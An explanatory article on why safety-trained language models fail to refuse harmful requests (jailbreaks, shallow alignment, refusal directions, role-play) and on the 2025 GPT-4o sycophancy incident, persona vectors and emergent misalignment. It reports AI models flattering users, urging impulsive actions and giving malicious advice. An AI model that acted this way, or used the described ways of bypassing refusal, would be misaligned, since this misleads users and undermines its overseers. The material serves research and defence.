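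## Why do safety-trained models sometimes answer requests they should refuse?

Models mishandle glitch tokens because training hardly covered them, and safety training also leaves gaps. Developers fine-tune chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, ways of asking that get an answer anyway. A jailbreak gets a chatbot to use an ability that its developers trained it to withhold, whereas an adversarial image makes a classifier give a wrong answer.

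### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Training teaches a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. To refuse, the chatbot may then have to disobey a harmless-looking instruction or write something very unlikely to come next in ordinary text.

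One reason is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse.

Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design new jailbreaks for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The jailbreaks worked on all 32 requests in a set drawn from the developers' own safety tests. As a control, they reversed the instructions meant to create the conflict, and GPT-4 no longer gave any restricted answers. They argued that larger models won't solve the problem, because the objectives will still conflict and the gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers may grow.

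The hypothesis led to new cases, which counts in its favour, but it doesn't predict how often a given prompt will succeed or describe what happens inside the network.

### Safety training that is a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. They took 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer $y$, and compared a safety-trained model with its base model (the version before fine-tuning). At each position $k$ in the answer, they measured how far apart the two models' predictions for the next token were:

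$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{safe}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction and $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far. In both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later tokens.

A few tokens can make a model look safe because base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 69 percent of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with the opening words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the wording.

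The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \; P(h_{2 \ldots n} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose training lowers the probability that a model produces the first token of a harmful answer to 0.001, but leaves the probability that it finishes the answer after that token at 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.0009, and the model passes its safety tests. But if anything causes it to produce the first token, it will still finish the harmful answer 90 percent of the time.

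Ordinary training does little to lower the chance that a model will continue a harmful answer once it has started one. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and these almost never begin harmfully once the model has learned to open with a refusal.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They mixed these with ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. When an answer already contained five harmful tokens, the original model continued harmfully 42 percent of the time, and the retrained model did so 3 percent of the time. With 40 harmful tokens, retraining reduced the rate from 57 to 4.5 percent. Other kinds of jailbreak also worked less often, though one still succeeded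 on 18 percent of the instructions. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

The same account suggests why fine-tuning can remove safety training so quickly, even when the new data is harmless. Early in such fine-tuning, the first few tokens have the largest gradients, and their probabilities change the most. Qi and colleagues designed a loss that multiplies the usual gradient at token $t$ by

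$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, $\pi_\theta$ is the model during fine-tuning and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly to protect that position. The weight starts at 1. If fine-tuning makes a token ten times more likely, the weight drops to 0.02 at $\beta_t = 2$, the value for the second to fifth tokens, but only to 0.89 at $\beta_t = 0.1$, the value for later ones.

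After ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 23 percent of the instructions. The protected loss reduced this to 3 percent, and the summaries were almost as good. Even when the fine-tuning data was harmful, the protected loss reduced the rate from 89 percent to 5. These results support the account well, because the protection is concentrated on five tokens. As a defence, though, the protected loss only helps a company that runs the fine-tuning itself, because someone who has downloaded the weights can use any loss.

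### One direction that controls refusal

How a model begins its answer depends on its activations just before it starts writing. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied those activations in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed directions by subtracting each model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. In every model, removing one of these directions from the activations stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B answered a question about the health benefits of yoga by saying that yoga could be dangerous.

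Arditi and colleagues tested both removing and adding the direction, which gives much stronger evidence than a probe would, and the result held in five model families. But they computed a candidate direction for each layer and several token positions, then chose the one that controlled refusal best. Their experiment shows that a single direction is enough to control refusal, not whether other directions would work as well.

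In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found other refusal directions by using gradient descent to search for ones that control refusal while leaving harmless answers unchanged. This gave a direction with fewer side effects than the one found by subtracting averages. Removing the averaged direction from Gemma 2 9B cut its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the new one cut it to 56.7. The averaged direction must therefore encode something besides refusal.

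They also found whole cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $n$ perpendicular vectors $b_i$. All the models they tested had cones with up to five dimensions, although some directions in the larger cones had weak effects.

Perpendicular refusal directions can still belong to the same mechanism. Removing one weakened another in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore called two directions independent only if removing either one did not change the other's strength in any layer. Several directions passed this test, and removing more of them together had a larger effect, which suggests that refusal has several partly separate causes. A gradient search may find directions that the model rarely uses, but they showed that changing only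 the prompt could weaken one of the directions they found.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) helps to reconcile evidence for a single refusal direction with evidence for many. It compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals of unsafe requests, tasks the model can't do and requests that are too vague. Each set had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were closer to each other than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features common to all refusals, with other features shaping the style of each kind.

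### Recognizing harm without refusing

The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it might represent harmfulness rather than refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested this in three open models by comparing two token positions, the last token of the user's request and the last formatting token between the request and the answer.

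One study examined a model's activations at two points: the end of the request and just before the answer. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the first point resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the second they resembled those for harmless requests it had accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. For instance, the model may refuse a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room even though it represents the question as harmless.

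To test the directions' causal effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This separated the two directions, which can both make a model refuse in normal use. However, "No" is also a kind of refusal, so the refusal direction may simply make negative replies more likely. That would still support the view that it represents the response more than the harmfulness of the request.

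Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Jailbreaks that rely on persuasion sometimes make the model represent the request as harmless. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal.

They used this signal to build Latent Guard, a filter that checks whether a request's activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless examples. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained as a safety filter. Both filters judged only requests the chatbot had handled wrongly.

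| Chatbot | Requests it got wrong | Llama Guard 3 | Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Refused but harmless | 84.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Answered but harmful | 45.5 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Refused but harmless | 50.0 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Answered but harmful | 37.3 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | Refused but harmless | 50.0 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | Answered but harmful | 59.4 | 54.6 |

Latent Guard needs only 200 examples and no second model. But it missed almost half of the harmful requests that Qwen2 had answered, so a model that complies doesn't always represent the request as harmful.

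### How role-play weakens refusal

A model is more likely to answer a harmful request when the prompt places it in a role-play, even though the request itself is still in plain view. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, investigated where the refusal gets lost. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and subtracted the average activations for the harmless requests from those for the harmful ones. If $r$ is this difference for plain requests and $\delta$ is the difference within a role-play,

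$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{|r|^2}$$

measures how much of the original signal remains. It is 1 if the signal along $r$ is as strong as before and 0 if it has disappeared.

When role-play had overcome the refusal, $\rho$ in the later layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the answer. When the model still refused, $\rho$ at those tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. In two of the models, the plain requests came with a standard system message that the role-play prompts lacked, which could have affected the comparison. The third model, Gemma, had no system message in either case and showed the same pattern.

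Chowdhury and colleagues then replaced the outputs of three attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with those from a prompt that lacked one part of the role-play. Harmful answers fell by 56 percentage points on requests that they had not used to choose the heads. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have this effect. The result shows that these heads matter, but they did not find a complete route from the request to the refusal. How much each part of the role-play mattered also depended on which other parts were present.

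When the researchers instead shifted the activations before the answer to undo part of the role-play, they restored refusal but also made the models refuse more of the harmless requests. The refusal rate on those requests rose by 33.5 percentage points for Llama and 87.4 points for Gemma, so a safeguard built on this edit would make Gemma nearly useless for role-play.

### The pull of an unfinished sentence

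These experiments all looked for a state the researchers had defined in advance. Anthropic's circuit tracing instead starts from a single response and works backwards. It replaces parts of the model with simpler features that people can interpret, then maps how these features affect one another and the next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

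In one case, a jailbreak led Haiku to begin explaining how to make a bomb. At first, the model represented the topic but not the user's desire to make a bomb. Once it had started a sentence, features that favour grammatical text pushed it to finish and competed with features that favoured refusal. The model could refuse more easily at the start of a new sentence.

The same pull can prolong a refusal. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes, Haiku refused a harmless question about detecting bombs because the key word had an unusual spelling. Its answer began as a refusal, then wrongly implied that the user had asked about creating explosives. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features partway through the sentence, the model correctly named bomb detection. It had apparently mentioned a harmful act because its sentence had begun as a refusal and had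 to name something to refuse.

These explanations are detailed but cover only a few responses, and Anthropic chose cases where the method worked. The map did not show why the unusual spelling triggered the refusal, because much of the influence came from activity that the simpler features did not capture.

### How the findings fit together

The studies suggest that the model represents harm while reading the request, that this representation affects its state just before it answers, and that this state determines the opening words. The rest of the answer usually follows from those words. A failure can occur at any stage. Mismatched generalization may keep the model from recognizing harm, role-play can weaken the link from harm to refusal, and once the model has started to comply, it can continue.

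Anthropic's work offers one possible reason why safety-trained models sometimes answer requests they should refuse. Anthropic found that Haiku's general features for harmful requests combine many features for specific kinds of harmful content. Fine-tuning probably created the general features, because they are active mainly in conversations, while the specific ones are active mainly on pretraining text.

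No single experiment has tested the whole sequence in one model. Repeating Chowdhury and colleagues' measurements on Llama-2 before and after Qi and colleagues' retraining would show whether the retraining strengthens the link between harm and refusal or creates a separate tendency to break off an answer partway through. For now, the refusal direction is a well-tested local mechanism for turning refusal on and off in many open models, but it doesn't predict which requests a new model will refuse.

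### Defences built on these findings

Later work has tried to make safety training affect more of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with direct preference optimization, which is commonly used and trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Averaged over three models, the staged method suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as direct preference optimization did. The paper credits this stronger suppression for the models' better resistance when an answer has already started harmfully.

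*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a monitor that checks an answer while the model is writing it. The monitor inserts the formatting tokens that normally introduce an answer and reads the model's activations there. Harmful content was much easier to detect at these tokens than at the words of the answer, and detection became easier as the answer grew longer. The monitor can stop the answer, so it matters less whether the model itself uses this information.

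The research has led to new defences as well as better descriptions of the failure. For example, HARC, a 2026 method that Chowdhury and colleagues cite, trains the model to link its harmfulness and refusal signals. However, Qi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested their defences only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a defence that blocks known jailbreaks may not block new ones.

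### Reasoning models and closed models

Nearly all the internal evidence comes from open chat models that answer immediately. The main exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic could study because it owns the model. Outside researchers can test how closed models behave, as Wei and colleagues did, but can't read or change their activations.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, may fail differently. Their first tokens start the reasoning, not the answer, so Qi and colleagues' result doesn't carry over directly. The extra text could give the model more chances to detect harm and refuse, but it could also give the model more text to stay consistent with. Chowdhury and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen3-14B with its reasoning switched off. They cite another 2026 role-play study in which models gave harmful answers even after noting the risk in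 their written reasoning.

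## What made ChatGPT sycophantic in April 2025?

In April 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter users who had done nothing to encourage it. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's 2 May post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or judgement.

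### The update and its reversal

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

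OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to the later post-mortem, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

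This can happen even if the primary signal works perfectly. Suppose it scores an honest answer 0.3 above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. With a weight of 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.1 on user feedback, the honest answer scores 0.22 higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy. Offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed datasets, generally looked good. The small share of users who received the update in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

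Accounts of the testers' warning differ. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some testers worried more about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, says the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too sycophantic. The investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cites four employees who said people using this version were more likely to come back daily. If the flattery brought them back, it improved the version's A/B test results.

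### What OpenAI measured and what it believed

OpenAI observed the behaviour and the test results directly, but was less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the changes combined to produce sycophancy, and it said user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. The post-mortem doesn't give sycophancy rates or the weights of the reward signals.

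It also doesn't report an experiment that would separate the causes, such as retraining the model several times and leaving out a different change each time. The rollback reversed all the changes at once, so it fixed the problem without showing which of them mattered. Outsiders can't do the retraining because they don't have the data, reward signals or weights.

It is unclear how new the training signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons was. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after the OpenAI post it discusses, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the buttons in this way before. But in its first explanation, OpenAI had described this feedback as a normal part of how it shapes its models.

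This risk was known before April 2025. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and found that the models learned to manipulate users. It attributed this to the imperfect feedback, not the training algorithm.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

The best-known evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which used 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the better answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model used these features to predict people's choices on new pairs and was right 71.3 percent of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

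Agreement with the user was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred, though it was not always the top one. The effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also preferred truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer higher 45 percent of the time.

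Some kinds of sycophancy, but not others, increased while Claude 2 was trained against this reward model. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when this reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) found that training against another reward model, Starling-RM, made a chatbot's feedback on poems only slightly more sycophantic.

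Agreement is often the right response, which complicates the evidence. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues graded answers in three preference datasets and judged whether each user's claim was valid. The datasets were HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues used; Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of a public website; and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

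| Dataset | Gap for all claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is therefore weak overall and depends on who is rating and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so the gaps don't show how sycophantic a model trained on the data would become.

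They also found some support for OpenAI's suspicion about memory. When they put a short profile of the user directly before a question, 14 models agreed inappropriately 7 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, so these figures don't show how much real memories affect ChatGPT.

### How a small reward for agreement changes a model

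Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training against a reward makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let $r(y)$ be the answer's reward. Training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

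where $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage and $\beta$ is the optimization pressure. A larger $\beta$ makes it cheaper to move away from $\pi_0$. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{\beta r}\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average over the original model's answers. The change in the rate of agreement is then

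$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[A] - \mathbb{E}_0[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[A e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}_0[A]\,\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when the original model's more agreeable answers tend to have higher values of $e^{\beta r}$.

When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is about $1 + \beta r$ and $Z$ is about 1. Adding a constant doesn't affect a covariance, so the change is approximately $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_0(A, r)$. If the original model agrees with probability $p$, and agreeing answers earn $\Delta$ more reward on average than correcting ones, this becomes

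$$\beta \, p(1-p)\, \Delta$$

Suppose the original model agrees half the time and agreement earns 0.5 more reward. At $\beta = 1$, agreement rises by 12.5 percentage points, to about 62 percent. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another, the exact formula gives nearly the same figure at $\beta = 1$ and 88 percent at $\beta = 4$. A model that starts out agreeing only 2 percent of the time reaches just 3.3 percent at $\beta = 1$, because training can only reweight answers that the model already gives.

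Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample showing that the average gap can mislead when rewards vary a lot. In it, every agreeing answer earns 1, while a correcting answer earns 5 one time in ten and otherwise 0, so agreement earns 0.5 more on average. If the original model agrees half the time, agreement rises to 51 percent at $\beta = 0.1$ but falls to 15 percent at $\beta = 1$, because training then strongly favours the few corrections that earn 5.

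### From biased raters to a biased reward

The usual way to train a reward model assumes that people choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry model,

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_0)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid. Solving for the difference in reward gives

$$r(y_1) - r(y_0) = \log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 62 percent of the time, the reward difference is about 0.5, as in the example above. At $\beta = 1$ the trained model also agrees about 62 percent of the time. At $\beta = 4$ it agrees much more often, so training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

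Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, the average reward gap equals the average of these log-odds over all pairs of one agreeing and one correct answer. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still earn less reward on average. Suppose 90 percent of them beat correct answers 60 percent of the time, while the other 10 percent are so bad that they win only 1 percent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 percent of comparisons, but their average log-odds are about −0.1.

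They suggest that raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. In the second case, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer. They didn't test this, but thumbs-up data meets that condition, since users usually rate answers to their own prompts. The Bradley-Terry step doesn't apply directly to thumbs, which rate one answer at a time, but the covariance result holds for any reward.

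### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer replaces the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda A$, where

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\beta r} \mid A = 1]}{\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\beta r} \mid A = 0]}\right\}$$

In the simple example, $\lambda$ is 0.5, which cancels the advantage of agreement. The paper proves that, of all the models that agree no more often than the original, the resulting model is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. It keeps whatever sycophancy the original model had. The method also needs a reliable way to detect false beliefs and agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training.

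They have not trained a model with this exact correction, but *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* had already reduced sycophancy by subtracting a probe's estimate of it from the reward.

They tested the diagnosis instead. For each question with a suggested wrong answer or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", they had a model write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored these answers. On about 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

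They then sampled several answers to each prompt from a different language model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, agreement rose on prompts where agreeing answers had earned higher rewards and fell on the others. This confirms the predicted direction, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. The agreeing and correcting answers were also written under different instructions, so the reward models may have been responding partly to an encouraging style.

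The theory shows how GPT-4o could have become sycophantic, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it happened that way, because the calculation requires the reward gap, the optimization pressure and the earlier model's rate of agreement. Even full access to the ratings might not reveal the whole cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that preference datasets rarely record the conditions under which people rated answers. If stress, for example, pushed many raters towards the same kind of answer, collecting more ratings wouldn't average out the bias. This is a hypothesis they have not yet tested.

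### The goblin investigation

A year after the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI published a better-documented investigation of a less harmful habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4.

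The first clue was that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT let users choose. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses did.

OpenAI then compared answers with and without creature words that the model had written for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the words from that of the playful style around them. Replacing "goblin" with a plain noun in the same answer and scoring it again would isolate the word's effect.

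The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but over the course of training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Rewarded answers contained goblins, some of the model's answers became examples for later fine-tuning, and the next model then used the word more readily. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and a further search turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

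OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 still overused these words because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool. The evidence is much stronger than for GPT-4o because OpenAI counted the words and traced them through several stages of training. But OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the suspect reward and data, which would be the most direct test.

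### What a training history leaves out

Both investigations looked for the cause in the rewards and data that shaped the network. That is enough for a developer who wants to remove a bad incentive, and it can count as a mechanistic explanation in the broad sense, since rewards and weight updates are parts of the training process. However, the goblin account doesn't explain how a reward given under one prompt changes answers under others. OpenAI says only that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a behaviour stays confined to the conditions where it was rewarded. Prompts with and without the Nerdy instructions use many of the same weights, and this overlap, which also causes catastrophic forgetting, may explain the spread, but OpenAI doesn't report measuring it.

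The covariance result describes a model only as a list of answers with probabilities, so it applies equally to a model that recognizes the user's mistake but agrees anyway and to one that comes to treat the mistake as true. These two models might need different remedies, and telling them apart requires evidence from inside the network, such as its attention heads or persona vectors (directions linked to character traits).

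## What happens inside a model when it gives in to a user?

A model that endorses a user's mistake may have failed to retrieve the right answer, or it may have represented the right answer and suppressed it. The flattery may also be part of a broader change in the model's character. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by reading and changing activations, mostly in small open models.

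### Directions for character traits

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find a direction for a character trait. Researchers supply the name of a trait, such as sycophancy, and a short description. The software writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that discourage it, collects the model's responses to both, and subtracts one set of average activations from the other:

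$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}$$

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in much the same way. To test whether a trait's vector $v$ affects behaviour, Anthropic added it to the activations of two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The sycophancy vector made the models flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent facts. The vectors were also active before a response began, so researchers could use them to predict what kind of response would follow.

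Reducing sycophancy by steering with a vector doesn't show that the model normally becomes sycophantic by moving along that vector. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, extracted without examples of sycophancy. The best of these reduced sycophancy 68 percent as much as a purpose-built vector in a Gemma model and 98 percent as much in a Qwen model. The role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the purpose-built ones.

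Persona vectors can also help predict the effects of fine-tuning. Anthropic trained models on datasets with various faults and found that shifts along the vectors correlated strongly with changes in behaviour. To predict the shift before training, the researchers compared the responses in a dataset with the ones the model would have written itself:

$$\Delta P = \frac{(\bar h_{\text{data}} - \bar h_{\text{model}}) \cdot v}{|v|}$$

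The second term matters because flattering data won't push a model far if it already flatters just as much.

They tested this measure on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million real chatbot conversations. Training on the conversations that scored highest for sycophancy made a model more sycophantic than training on random ones, and training on the lowest-scoring ones usually made it less so. This held even after a language model filtered out responses that openly showed the trait. Some of the high-scoring conversations were requests for romantic role-play, which few people would think to remove from a dataset to make a model less sycophantic.

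### Preventing a change of character

Anthropic tried two ways of stopping bad data from changing a model's character. Subtracting the vector after training reversed the change but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Adding the vector only during training prevented much of the change with little or no loss on MMLU.

It seems odd to prevent sycophancy by adding it, but a one-dimensional example shows why it can work. Suppose the data fit best when the activation along $v$ is 1, and the model starts at 0. If the weights supply an amount $a$ and the researchers add $\alpha$, the loss is

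$$\tfrac12 (a + \alpha - 1)^2$$

and its gradient with respect to $a$ is $a + \alpha - 1$. Without steering, training raises $a$ to 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the gradient is zero from the start, so the weights don't change and the model keeps its old character once the steering stops. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, training lowers $a$ to −0.5, which leaves the model with less of the trait than it had before.

The method might damage a model trained on good data. In a preliminary check on only one dataset, the researchers added the vector for "evil" while training a model on correct medical advice. The model's MMLU score was 72.4 before training, 68.8 after training without steering, and 72.3 after the same training with the vector added.

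### When narrow training changes the whole character

Training on an Anthropic dataset that contained only wrong solutions to maths problems made models malicious, sycophantic and more likely to make things up. This is an example of emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

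*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning, kept the 1,000 with the largest increases, and steered the model with each one. A feature they call the toxic persona controlled misalignment most strongly. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting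 it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several other strong features were related to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthens whichever ones make the new data more likely. Suppose a model behaves like a malicious character 1 percent of the time and like a helpful assistant otherwise, and that the malicious character writes insecure code with probability 0.9 and the assistant with probability 0.05. The overall probability of insecure code is then about 0.06. Raising the malicious character's share to 50 percent increases that probability to about 0.48, which lowers the training loss but also makes the model more likely to do everything else that character does.

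The explanation doesn't fully account for why training the assistant to write insecure code also changed its other behaviour. One clue is that rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers during reinforcement learning also made it broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, which carries too little information to describe a whole character, so the character was probably already in the model.

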